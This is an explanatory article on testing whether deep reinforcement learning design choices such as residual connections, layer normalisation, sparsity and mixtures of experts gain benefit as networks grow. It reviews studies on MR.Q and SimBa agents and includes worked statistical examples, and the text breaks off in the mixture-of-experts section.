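# Does the benefit of a network design in deep reinforcement learning grow with model size, and how should such claims be tested?

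## What it means for a design's benefit to grow with scale

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to choose actions that earn reward, using the network's own experience as training data. Many deep RL papers compare two versions of an agent that differ in one design choice, such as a normalisation layer or a shortcut between layers. Some report that one version scores higher and that its lead widens as the networks get bigger. The second claim is stronger and needs its own evidence, because a design can score higher at every size without its lead growing. A lead can also grow only because the other design gets worse as the networks get bigger.

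### How a deep RL agent learns

At each step the agent receives an observation (such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a simulated robot), picks an action, and receives a number, the reward. The agent is trained to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its network can have up to three parts. An encoder turns the observation into a list of numbers, the features. A critic uses the features to estimate how much reward will follow. An actor chooses the action. Value-based methods learn a critic and take the action with the highest estimate, policy-based methods optimise the actor directly, and actor-critic methods adjust the actor according to the critic's estimates (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*).

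No one supplies the critic with correct answers, because the total reward that follows a state becomes known only much later and depends on how the agent goes on to play. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets round this by training the critic towards its own later estimate. Write V(s) for the critic's estimate in state s. After one step the agent holds a reward r and stands in a new state s′, and the update is

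V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α sets the size of the correction and the bracket is the TD error. Take an invented case: the critic's estimate is 10, the agent earns a reward of 1, the estimate for the next state is 12, and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the TD error is 1.8, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 10.18. Researchers call this bootstrapping, since estimates build on other estimates.

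In a neural network, each update changes weights that also help produce the estimates for other states, so the targets change as the critic learns. The data change too, because an agent that plays better reaches new parts of the game. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these two shifts target non-stationarity and input non-stationarity. An ordinary image classifier faces neither, because its photographs and their labels stay the same throughout training.

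### Why larger networks often scored lower

Networks in deep RL are small compared with language models. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a robot arm, gives two or three layers of 64 to 256 units as the usual range. Going beyond three layers of 256 units brought no benefit on one of its two control tasks, while a fourth layer helped slightly on the other.

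Larger networks often perform worse than smaller ones. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a value-based agent called PQN on two Atari games with networks of increasing depth and width. Only the shallow networks reached high scores. In the deeper ones, both the scores and the gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, collapsed. The gradient at an early layer is a product with one factor for each later layer, so it can shrink exponentially with depth. For example, if each layer passed on 80 per cent of the gradient, about 1 per cent would remain after twenty layers.

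The same team showed with an image classifier that depth alone does not explain the collapse. With fixed labels, deep and shallow networks both fitted the data. When the researchers periodically reshuffled the labels during training, the shallow networks partly recovered after each change, but the deep ones failed. The experiment isolates moving targets from the other difficulties of RL, such as rare rewards and poor exploration, and suggests that size and shifting data harm training in combination.

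Researchers use a few standard measures of that damage. Plasticity loss is a network's declining ability to learn from new data as training goes on. Klein and colleagues define it as the error of a previously trained network after it trains on a final task, minus the error on the same task of a network that started the task from fresh random weights. A positive difference means the earlier training did harm.

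A dormant neuron is a unit whose output stays near zero and so contributes almost nothing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that the number of dormant neurons grows during training. Researchers usually count a unit as dormant if its average absolute output, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a chosen threshold.

Effective feature rank measures roughly how many independent directions the features use. It is calculated from the singular values of the feature matrix, which measure how strongly the features extend along each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number k for which the k largest singular values make up at least a set share of the total. For example, if the singular values were 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1 and the share were 90 per cent, the effective rank would be 2, even though the features have four dimensions. When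 the rank is low, different states can have similar features, which makes it harder for the critic to assign them different value estimates.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues found more dormant neurons and lower effective rank in deeper networks. It is less clear whether these are causes or symptoms, and Klein and colleagues leave the question open for dormant neurons. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about counting inactive units at all. Norton trained small agents on top of an encoder with fixed random weights. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed active, while the rest output zero for every input. Subtracting the average screen from each frame raised the number of active units to between 59 and 63 and made learning much faster. In Breakout, a lower learning rate also kept more units active, but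 those agents scored worse. The lower rate may itself have slowed their learning, and most of the comparisons rest on single runs. Still, counting active units does not replace measuring the score.

Enlarging a network can help if other parts of the training change with it. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) cites BBF, a 2023 agent that passed human-level scores on a short Atari test with a much larger network. BBF also relied on periodic resets of some layers, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and several other techniques. The 2026 paper still treats a loss of sample efficiency as the normal result of enlarging a network without such techniques.

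In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) multiplied the number of channels in an image encoder by 1, 2 and 4. The larger networks learned faster and did better on unfamiliar levels, though the gains varied between games. In the master's thesis *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance*, Berg found that wider networks mostly did at least as well as narrower ones, but in one scenario the scores rose with size and then fell. Comparing only two sizes in that scenario could show either a rise or a fall, depending on which two were used.

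### The gap and the interaction

Let A be the favoured design and B the alternative. The gap at size s is

D(s) = score of A at size s − score of B at size s,

and the interaction with scale is D(large) − D(small). A claim of growing benefit says that the interaction is positive. The same quantity equals A's gain from the extra size minus B's gain, a form that makes it easier to see where a widening comes from. The invented scores below all start from 600 for A and 560 for B.

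| Pattern | A and B when large | Gap, small to large | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | 750 and 650 | 40 to 100 | +60 |
| Constant | 700 and 660 | 40 to 40 | 0 |
| Narrowing | 700 and 690 | 40 to 10 | −30 |
| Crossover | 650 and 700 | 40 to −50 | −90 |
| Baseline collapse | 610 and 410 | 40 to 200 | +160 |

In a crossover, the design that performs better at small sizes performs worse at large ones. The gap between designs widens in a baseline collapse because the comparison design gets worse with size, while the favoured design hardly improves.

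Real results often mix the patterns. Suppose that as the network grows, A's score rises from 600 to 700 and B's falls from 560 to 500. The gap grows from 40 to 200, as in the last row of the table, but the gap alone does not separate A's gain from B's loss. Comparing each design at its own best size helps. B's best score is 560 in both the mixed case and the collapse, because anyone using B would keep the small network. A's best score beats it by 140 points in the mixed case (700 against 560) but by only 50 in the collapse (610 against 560).

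Creus Castanyer and colleagues report a real case of baseline collapse. They added shortcuts that carry the encoder's output directly to every later layer. As depth increased, the plain PQN agent collapsed, while the modified agent kept learning stably. In two simulated control tasks with another algorithm, PPO, the plain agent again collapsed as the network grew, but a version with shortcuts, normalisation and a different optimiser did not. The changes are useful, since they let networks learn at sizes where plain ones fail. But much of the growth in the performance gap comes from the plain networks' failure, so the gap at large sizes overstates the advantage over a plain network of sensible size.

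Each interaction combines four averages, one for each of two designs at each of two sizes. It includes the noise from all four, so it needs its own statistical test.

### Differences, ratios and score limits

Whether a benefit grows with model size can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose designs A and B score 20 and 10 with a small model, and 60 and 40 with a larger one. The difference doubles from 10 to 20, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. One paper could correctly report a growing benefit and another a shrinking one from the same four scores.

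Statisticians in other fields know this problem well. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. It cut the quitting rate from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 per cent among on-site workers. The effect was much larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but much larger for remote workers as a relative reduction (76 per cent against 30). Rohrer and Arslan argue that the measurement scale should depend on the decision at hand, and an employer who wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should use percentage points. The equivalent in deep RL would be to state, before looking at the results, whether points, ratios or some normalised score matters.

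Crossovers are more robust to rescaling. If design A scores higher at one model size and design B at another, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the reversal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, makes the same point about genes whose effect changes sign between environments, but adds that outliers can make the result unreliable in practice.

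Limits on the score cause a different distortion. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each of 1,000 steps. Scores therefore run from 0 to 1,000, and *dm_control* (2020), the paper that documents the software, notes that agents usually cannot reach a perfect 1,000. Suppose that A and B score 880 and 800 when small, and 990 and 930 when large (these figures are also invented). The gap narrows from 80 points to 60, but A's shortfall from 1,000 drops from 60 per cent of B's (120 against 200) to one seventh of it (10 against 70). A's benefit shrinks by the first measure and grows by the second. The ceiling left A only 120 points to gain, so the raw gap had little room to show a growing benefit.

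A floor on scores can instead make a design's benefit appear to grow with scale. If both small networks score close to zero on a hard task, the gap between them starts near zero, and any difference between the large networks will look like growth. Rohrer and Arslan warn that both floors and ceilings can produce interactions that do not exist in the underlying quantity. For scores at the ceiling, they suggest a statistical model that treats each one as a lower bound.

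### What counts as scale

A network can grow in width (the number of units or channels per layer) or in depth (the number of layers). A layer of w units that feeds another layer of w units has about w² weights, so d such layers have about d × w². Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. In the image encoders of Cobbe and colleagues, multiplying the channels by k likewise multiplied the parameters by about k².

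Making a network either twice as wide or four times as deep can quadruple its parameters, but there is no reason to expect a design to help both networks equally. For instance, a shortcut between layers addresses the long product of factors that depth creates in the gradient, and adding width does not lengthen that product.

Scale can also refer to the amount of data (how many steps the agent takes in its environment) or to compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. A large network uses more compute than a small one over the same number of steps, so giving both the same compute means the large one gets fewer updates. A design's benefit may appear to grow with network size when the networks train for the same number of steps, but not when they use the same compute.

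Other settings tend to change along with size. Cobbe and colleagues lowered the learning rate as they widened their networks. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports clear gains from 32 million to 308 million parameters in models that learned from recorded experience, then an apparent plateau up to 736 million. But because of memory limits, the largest model trained on batches of 384 examples, while the others used 1,024, so the smaller batches may partly explain the plateau. Researchers also usually choose an agent's learning rate and other settings at its default scale, the network size at which they first published and tuned it. A plain design that fails at eight times that size may have failed because its settings were not retuned.

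### Benchmarks and summary scores

Most of the evidence comes from three families of tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers a common interface to Atari 2600 games, and a full evaluation today covers more than 50 of them. Procgen, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 16 games with levels generated by a program, so researchers can test agents on levels new to them. According to *V-Simba* (2026), tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite range from one with 3 numbers for the state and 1 for the action to one with 223 for the state and 38 for the action.

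Raw scores differ enormously between Atari games, so researchers usually rescale them until random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Even then, a single game can dominate the average. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). The IQM pools the scores from all tasks and seeds (independent repetitions of a training run with different random numbers), drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For invented scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 2 and 50, the ordinary mean is about 6.8 and the IQM is 0.55. Because it drops the extreme scores, the IQM can miss a benefit confined to the hardest or easiest tasks.

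To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap. They draw runs at random, with replacement, separately within each task, recompute the IQM, and repeat this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Such intervals matter because papers typically report only 3 to 10 runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a test with 26 games and two to three hours of play per game, and found that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs. The IQM needs fewer, though with 3 runs its bootstrap intervals are still too narrow. When they re-examined published results on six DeepMind Control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. Those comparisons were made at a single model size, and a claim that a benefit grows with size is harder to establish from the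 same kind of data.

### Why the answer matters

Large training runs are expensive, so researchers test designs on small networks and use the best ones in large networks. This works if the performance gap between designs stays constant or widens with size. If there is a crossover, researchers who rely on the small experiment will choose the wrong design. If the baseline collapses at larger sizes, a change that large networks need can look minor in the small experiment.

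Forecasts of AI progress also depend on whether a design's benefit grows with scale. The clearest evidence comes from language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less compute a newer design needs to match an older one. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most of the other improvements tested gave roughly the same saving at every size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at very small scale.

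An estimate of how fast algorithms improve therefore depends on the size of the models tested and the older design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit varies with compute. They trained models of at most 29 million parameters, so this figure depends on extrapolating fitted curves far beyond that size.

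## Normalisation, residual connections and sparsity on two control tasks at three sizes

In *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six network designs at up to three sizes, separately for the encoder, critic and actor of one agent. They posted the paper in October 2025 and later renamed it *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They make several claims that a design's benefit grows with model size. Most concern shortcuts between layers, and the narrowest concerns whether such a shortcut should start before or after a normalisation step.

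### The agent, the designs and the sizes

The agent is MR.Q (Model-based Representations for Q-learning), whose three modules learn from different signals. The encoder learns to predict the reward, the next state and whether the episode ends over the next five steps. The critic learns by temporal differences, and the actor learns to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. A design can therefore help one module and harm another, and a test that changed all three at once would mix the two effects.

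The two tasks, Dog Run and Humanoid Run, come from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent has to make a simulated body run, setting 38 numbers at each step for the dog and 24 for the humanoid. Ma and colleagues picked them as the hardest tasks in the suite and averaged each result over 8 seeds. Hard tasks leave more room for scores to improve. Extra capacity is also most likely to matter on them, so the results may not carry over to tasks that a small network already handles well.

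The designs differ in activation function, layer normalisation and residual connections. Each unit passes its input through an activation function. ReLU outputs max(0, x), so a unit whose input stays negative outputs zero and gets no gradient. ELU gives the same output for positive inputs but eˣ − 1 for negative ones, which lets some gradient through. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread for each input. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block has to learn only a correction.

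Two of the six designs have just an activation function, ReLU or ELU. Two more add layer normalisation, and the remaining two add both layer normalisation and residual connections. No design has residual connections without normalisation, so the study can show their effect only in normalised networks.

At default scale, each network has a hidden width of 512 and one block of two linear layers. Ma and colleagues also tested two larger sizes, with both the width and the number of blocks set to 3 and 5 times the default, so the largest network has a width of 2,560 and five blocks. Its blocks contain about 5² × 5 = 125 times as many weights as the default, but the layers at either end grow less, so the encoder as a whole goes from 2 million parameters to 154 million. That is a factor of about 77, a little under two orders of magnitude, although Ma and colleagues describe the range as three orders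 of magnitude. They may have meant that the three encoder sizes fall in the millions, the tens of millions and the hundreds of millions.

| Module | Parameters at 1×, 3× and 5× | Growth | Other modules during the test | Designs tested at all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2M, 37M, 154M | 77-fold | Default critic and actor | ELU only |
| Critic | 3M, 33M, 139M | 46-fold | 37M encoder, default actor | ReLU and ELU |
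| Actor | 1.3M, 16M, 69M | 53-fold | 37M encoder, default critic | ReLU only |

Width and depth change together in all of these comparisons, so none of them shows which of the two a design responds to.

### What shortcuts added in each module

At 2 million parameters, encoders without layer normalisation failed to train properly, and ELU did much better than ReLU. Residual connections added very little. In an ELU encoder without normalisation, the effective rank of the features fell rapidly during training, and adding layer normalisation prevented the fall, which may explain why encoders without it failed.

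At 37 and 154 million parameters, residual connections became essential. The encoder with ELU, normalisation and residual connections performed strongly at every size under ordinary training. Without residual connections, the same encoder scaled better when the team removed some of its weights, and without normalisation it failed altogether. The benefit of residual connections therefore grew with size, from almost nothing to a large gap. Part of this growth probably comes from the encoder without residual connections getting worse, since Ma and colleagues describe the full design as maintaining its performance rather than improving steeply. They present their scores only in charts, so it is hard to quantify how much of the growth this explains.

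The small gap at 2 million parameters is to be expected, because a shortcut helps by letting gradients bypass layers where they can shrink. The default stack has only one block, with two linear layers, while the largest has five blocks with ten linear layers in total.

To test the critics, the team used the strong 37-million-parameter encoder with all three ingredients. The six critic designs scored similarly at 3 million parameters, and only layer normalisation made a consistent difference. At 33 and 139 million parameters, critics without residual connections collapsed under ordinary training. Critics with residual connections avoided the most severe collapse, but they did not scale well either.

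This is a clear case of baseline collapse. Someone limited to ordinary training would do best with the small critic, and the choice of design hardly matters at that size.

The strong encoder also affects the size of the interaction. Ma and colleagues suggest that good features make the value of an action close to a linear function of those features, which is easier for the critic to learn. With a weaker encoder, the six designs might have differed more at 3 million parameters, leaving less room for the gap to grow. The claim that small critics differ little holds for critics that use an encoder more than ten times their size.

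Periodically replacing connections during training reduced the number of dormant neurons in the largest critics. Without residual connections, however, the effective rank, another measure of network health, still collapsed, even when few neurons were dormant.

Shortcuts also helped with a different algorithm on different tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues took a PQN agent with five blocks and varied how many of the blocks received a direct connection from the encoder. The score on the Atari-10 benchmark rose steadily as the number of connected blocks increased from one to five. They ran this comparison at only one network size, so it shows that the connections help in a large network but not how the benefit changes with size.

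In actors, layer normalisation helped throughout, but replacing ReLU with ELU lowered the score considerably. Ma and colleagues suggest that the zeros ReLU produces are useful when a network learns a policy directly. They say ELU helped in encoders and critics, although in their default-size critics only normalisation had much effect. The advantage of ReLU does not hold across algorithms either. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trains goal-reaching agents by a contrastive method and reports that deep networks scaled worse with ReLU than with Swish, a smoother activation function.

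When the actors grew to 16 and 69 million parameters, normalisation and residual connections became necessary. ReLU actors without residual connections collapsed at the largest size under every training method the team tried. How the effect of the activation function changes with size is mostly unknown, because the team scaled up only ELU encoders and ReLU actors. They measured ELU's advantage in encoders and its disadvantage in actors at the default size.

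### Learning rates tuned for small networks

Some of the large networks may have collapsed because their training settings suited smaller ones. Ma and colleagues list a single learning rate for each module: 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.0003 for both the critic and the actor. Only the widths and numbers of blocks change with scale in their table of settings, so the learning rates appear to have been the same at every size.

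At the same learning rate, one update can change the output of a wide layer more than that of a narrow one. AdamW, the optimiser used in these experiments, moves each weight by a step that depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. A unit that sums over 2,560 inputs can therefore shift about five times as far in one update as a unit that sums over 512. Layer normalisation cancels some of that shift by rescaling the result. Part of the advantage of normalised designs at large sizes could therefore be that they tolerate a learning rate that is too high for the other designs.

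How much this matters is uncertain. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that the best learning rate falls as models grow, with a correlation of −0.75. But a default of 0.0003 gave about the same data efficiency as a tuned value, and in one set of sweeps the best rate was always either 0.0002 or 0.0003. This suggests that tuning matters little for networks that already train well. It is weaker evidence about plain networks close to collapse, which may have a narrower range of workable settings.

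Other results suggest that collapse can depend on how the initial weights and the updates change with width. *Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested value networks on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The scaling rule with the highest peak return, 79.6, also led to divergence and a collapse in rank when the networks were wide. A different rule, maximal update parametrisation, prevented both in every setting tried, but learning was more cautious. CartPole is a toy problem, but Lee, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report consistent results in *CompleteP for RL*. Using a rule designed to keep a network's features changing during training at any size, they found that settings chosen on small agents carried over more reliably to large ones.

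Both results show that a fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each design at each size. Any remaining gap would then be stronger evidence of the architecture's effect. Neither result shows that the plain critics of Ma and colleagues would have worked at 139 million parameters with better settings.

### A shortcut before or after normalisation

The claim about placement concerns two ways of building the same block. In the version that Ma and colleagues call pre-layer, the shortcut starts before anything else happens to the input:

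y = F(x) + x,

where F stands for the whole block, with its normalisation, activation and linear layers. In the post-layer version the block first normalises the input and applies the activation function, and the shortcut starts from the result:

y = G(F′(x)) + F′(x).

Here F′ is the normalisation and activation step (the prime does not mean a derivative), and G is the rest of the block.

Suppose the input is (3, 1, −1, −3). The pre-layer shortcut carries these numbers unchanged. Layer normalisation turns them into about (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), and ReLU then sets the negative ones to zero, so the post-layer shortcut carries (1.34, 0.45, 0, 0). An input ten times as large would give the same result. The post-layer shortcut therefore loses both the overall size of the input and the difference between its two negative values. ELU would preserve that difference in a compressed form but would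 still lose the overall size.

The placement also affects gradients, and here depth comes in. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of each function and I for the identity matrix, which leaves a gradient unchanged. The derivative of a pre-layer block is

I + J(F),

and that of a post-layer block is

(I + J(G)) · J(F′).

The gradient at the bottom of a stack contains the product of one such factor for each block. Multiplying out the pre-layer product gives many terms, one of which is simply I: a route along which the gradient reaches the first block intact, however many blocks there are. In the post-layer product every term contains J(F′) from every block. If that step passed on 70 per cent of the gradient, 70 per cent would remain after one block, 34 per cent after three and 17 per cent after five. (The step can also enlarge gradients, since normalisation divides by the spread of its inputs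 and the spread may be small.)

Language-model researchers debate a closely related choice between Pre-Norm and Post-Norm. A Post-Norm block normalises after the shortcut has rejoined the main path. Stacked post-layer blocks do almost the same thing, although a single one looks different. If u is the output of F′ in one post-layer block, the output of F′ in the next is F′(u + G(u)), which is a Post-Norm block whose normalising step includes an activation function.

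*Transforming Rank* (2026) examined how the placement of normalisation affects the rank of the derivative matrix in deep networks. When normalisation came after the addition, the rank collapsed with depth as fast as it did without normalisation. Normalising inside the branch, at either its input or its output, kept the rank above a minimum level. These results support the gradient argument, but they concern networks outside RL, and according to the paper, researchers still disagree about the best placement.

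An earlier example in RL is *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which moved layer normalisation off the main path of a transformer, leaving an unbroken route from the first layer to the last, and reported better results. It suggests that if each block outputs values near zero at the start of training, the encoded state arrives almost unchanged at the parts that choose actions and estimate value. The agent can then learn simple reactions to the current state before it learns to use its memory. This explanation has little to do with shrinking gradients.

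The ranking can also change with depth in the opposite direction from the one reported for MR.Q. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) trained small language models to imitate a larger one. When all the layers trained together from the start, Pre-Norm and Post-Norm reached almost the same loss, 2.7603 and 2.7607 (lower is better). When the researchers added blocks gradually during training, Post-Norm reached 2.7330 and Pre-Norm 2.7658. Post-Norm's loss minus Pre-Norm's was therefore 0.0332 lower with the gradual procedure. In that procedure, Pre-Norm was slightly ahead while the model had one block and fell behind once it had more, although the training stage changed along with the depth.

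Ma and colleagues ran their own comparison on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, at the default scale and at 3 times that scale. They report that the pre-layer version did better on both tasks and that its lead widened at the larger size, especially with greater depth. They show this in a chart without numerical scores, and in the text they report neither how much the lead widened nor a statistical test of the change. They also don't specify which module's blocks they changed, which matters because large critics in the same study deteriorated under ordinary training, while large encoders with shortcuts did not.

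The default network has one block in each stack and the larger one has three. With only one block, the post-layer input passes through the extra normalisation step once, so the pre-layer version has little to avoid. The gap between the two versions should widen somewhat from one block to three if the gradient argument is right, which makes the result believable, but it covers only the very beginning of the range where depth could matter.

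Noise could still account for much of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on one task vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 50 points. The standard error is then about 18 points for the average of 8 runs, 25 for the gap between two designs, and 35 for the change in that gap between two sizes. If a lead grew from 30 points to 90, the change of 60 would be less than two standard errors. Averaging the two tasks would reduce this noise, but it would not show how much the effect varies between tasks, and two tasks provide only one difference from which to estimate that.

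Two sizes are also too few to show the shape of the trend. The lead could keep growing, level off, or shrink again at 5 times the default scale, a size the team used in its other tests but not in this one. It is unclear from the text whether the pre-layer network improved with size or the post-layer network got worse, so the pattern could be another baseline collapse.

The comparison suggests that in MR.Q, on two difficult running tasks, starting the shortcut before normalisation matters more with three blocks than with one. Establishing a general rule would require testing more tasks and depths. It would also require explaining why BRO, a network for continuous control, scaled well with a shortcut that Ma and colleagues liken to the post-layer kind.

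### Removing connections, and keeping or changing the choice

The same study tested whether large networks train better with some of their connections removed. Static sparsity removes 60 per cent of the connections at random before training and never restores them. Large layers lose a larger share of their connections than small ones.

Dynamic sparsity also keeps 40 per cent of the connections active, but regularly replaces some of them using a method called RigL. Each update removes the active weights closest to zero and adds the same number of missing connections, choosing those with the largest gradients. In a layer with 1,000 possible weights, 400 are active, and an update that replaced 30 per cent of those would swap 120. The share replaced shrinks during training, so the pattern of connections stabilises.

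Two further methods change the sparsity itself. One starts with the full network and ends with 60 per cent of the connections gone, and the other does the reverse. Both follow the schedule

s(p) = s(end) + (s(start) − s(end)) · (1 − p)²,

where s is the sparsity and p the completed fraction of the schedule. Halfway through, the network that loses connections has already lost 45 per cent of them, so most of the change comes early.

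Ordinary training worked for the best encoders at 154 million parameters, so they needed none of these methods. Large critics did best with dynamic sparsity and large actors with static sparsity. In actors, the lead of static sparsity over the dynamic methods grew with size because the dynamic methods became more unstable. At default scale, the training methods hardly differed in either critics or actors.

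Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal each module receives. They argue that a critic benefits from new connections because its targets keep changing, while an actor needs stable gradients, which replacing connections disrupts. Consistent with this, they found more dormant neurons in large critics than in large actors. But they tested actors with a default critic and critics with a default actor, so the rest of the agent differed between the two tests.

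Work on small networks ranks the methods differently. *Sparse Gaussian-Mixture-Model Q-Functions via Hadamard Overparametrization for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why gradually pruning a full network can beat RigL and SET, a similar dynamic method. A full critic gives the actor reliable estimates early on, whereas a critic that starts out sparse gives poor ones. That explanation may apply less to a critic with 139 million parameters, which has plenty of weights left after pruning. The best kind of sparsity could therefore depend on network size, but no experiment described here tests the same agent at both small and large sizes. Many sparsity studies use only one size. For instance, *RNM-TD3* (2026) compares static and dynamic patterns in networks with two layers of 256 units.

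### The 362-million-parameter agent

The team combined its best choices into Module-Specific Training, which uses ordinary training for the encoder, dynamic sparsity for the critic and static sparsity for the actor. They applied it to an agent with all three modules at 5 times the default scale. This agent has 154 + 139 + 69 = 362 million parameters, compared with about 6.3 million at the default scale.

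The original MR.Q design, which has layer normalisation but no residual connections, failed completely at 362 million parameters. Adding residual connections prevented the collapse. The recipe then raised the score substantially, and kept the effective rank high and the share of dormant neurons low. On Dog Run, RigL beat SET in the critic. More sparsity helped up to a point, beyond which training could become unstable.

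The comparison with the original design mainly shows that the original cannot make use of this size. It does not measure how much an agent gains by going from 6.3 million to 362 million parameters, which someone paying for the larger agent would want to know. There is also a selection effect, because the team chose the recipe from many combinations of designs and training methods on Dog Run and Humanoid Run, then tested it with MR.Q on tasks from the same pair. Some of the combinations that looked best will have been lucky, and testing on new tasks would filter those out.

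The team partly checked these results with two other algorithms, SAC and DDPG, which are actor-critic methods without a separately trained encoder. They ran both with SimBa, a network that already combines normalisation and residual connections, and increased width alone, depth alone and both together. Ordinary training gave lower scores as the networks grew, while the recipe gave stable gains. In a SAC agent with 207 million parameters on Humanoid Run, dynamic sparsity again helped the critic and harmed the actor, so the pattern by module does not depend on MR.Q alone.

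### Pruning that hurts small networks and helps large ones

Four months earlier, much the same team had found a crossover with static sparsity alone (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They trained SimBa networks of two sizes, a default of about 4.5 million parameters and a large one of about 109 million, with SAC and DDPG on four of the hardest control tasks, using 8 seeds. Before training, they removed randomly chosen connections, from 10 to 90 per cent of the total in steps of 10.

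Light pruning modestly improved the default networks, but heavy pruning made them much worse. In the large networks, more pruning generally led to higher scores on all four tasks. On tasks such as Humanoid Walk and Dog Run, large sparse networks scored up to 40 per cent higher than full networks of the same size. Heavily pruned networks therefore scored lower than full ones at 4.5 million parameters but higher at 109 million.

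However, removing 90 per cent of the connections leaves the default network with about 0.45 million weights and the large network with 10.9 million, more than twice as many as the default network has before pruning. The default network may just have too few weights left for the task.

A second experiment in the June 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues deals with this by holding the number of trainable weights constant. Full networks performed best at twice the default width, or about 17 million parameters, and got worse beyond that. The team used this network as the reference and pruned larger networks to the same number of trainable weights, which meant removing about 84 per cent of the weights from a network of 109 million parameters. The larger sparse networks scored higher than the reference.

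This comparison is stronger evidence than the 40 per cent figure, which includes the damage that the extra parameters did to the full networks. It measures the sparse networks against the full network at its best size, so their lead cannot come from baseline collapse.

The June experiments also cover more sizes than the October ones. The critics were 256 to 2,560 units wide and two to eight blocks deep, and the team varied width and depth both separately and together. Full networks performed worse beyond twice the default width and with any increase in depth. The learning rate stayed at 0.0001 throughout, so the doubt about settings tuned for small networks applies here too.

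To find out why the large full networks fell behind, the team reset them periodically during training, a standard way to restore lost plasticity. Resets raised their scores considerably but did not help the large sparse networks. This suggests that plasticity loss was holding the full networks back and that sparsity had largely prevented it. The effective rank of the critic's features on Humanoid Run fits this explanation. It fell when the full network grew from 4.5 to 109 million parameters, and it rose with sparsity towards its maximum of 256.

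In two tasks where the agent learned from images, Ma and colleagues widened only the critic and averaged scores over 5 seeds. Scores with full critics rose gradually with width instead of collapsing, and removing 80 per cent of the connections from the wider critics raised scores further. On Atari 100k, the researchers tripled the width of the image encoder, and pruned networks generally did better than full ones. The best pruning level, 40 or 80 per cent, varied by game. They note that such a short test may not show the full benefit of larger networks.

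## Mixtures of experts in Atari agents

Like removing connections, using a mixture of experts is a way to keep a large layer trainable. It replaces the layer with several small networks, called experts, and a learned rule for dividing the input among them. In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) reported that Atari agents with a variant called Soft MoE scored higher as the number of experts grew, while ordinary agents scored lower as the same layer widened. Later experiments reproduced much of this pattern but pointed to a different cause.

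### How a Soft MoE layer works

The encoder of an Atari agent slides small filters over the game screen and outputs a grid of h × w positions, each with d numbers, one per channel. An ordinary agent flattens this grid into a list of h × w × d numbers and passes it to a dense layer, where every unit takes the whole list as input. Soft MoE replaces that dense layer and does not flatten the grid.

It first treats the d numbers at each position as one token, which gives m = h × w tokens. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix X. Each of the n experts has p input slots, and a learned matrix Φ with one column per slot produces a score for every pairing of a token with a slot. The dispatch weights turn the scores for each slot into proportions that sum to 1 across the tokens:

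D_ij = exp((XΦ)_ij) / Σ_i′ exp((XΦ)_i′j).

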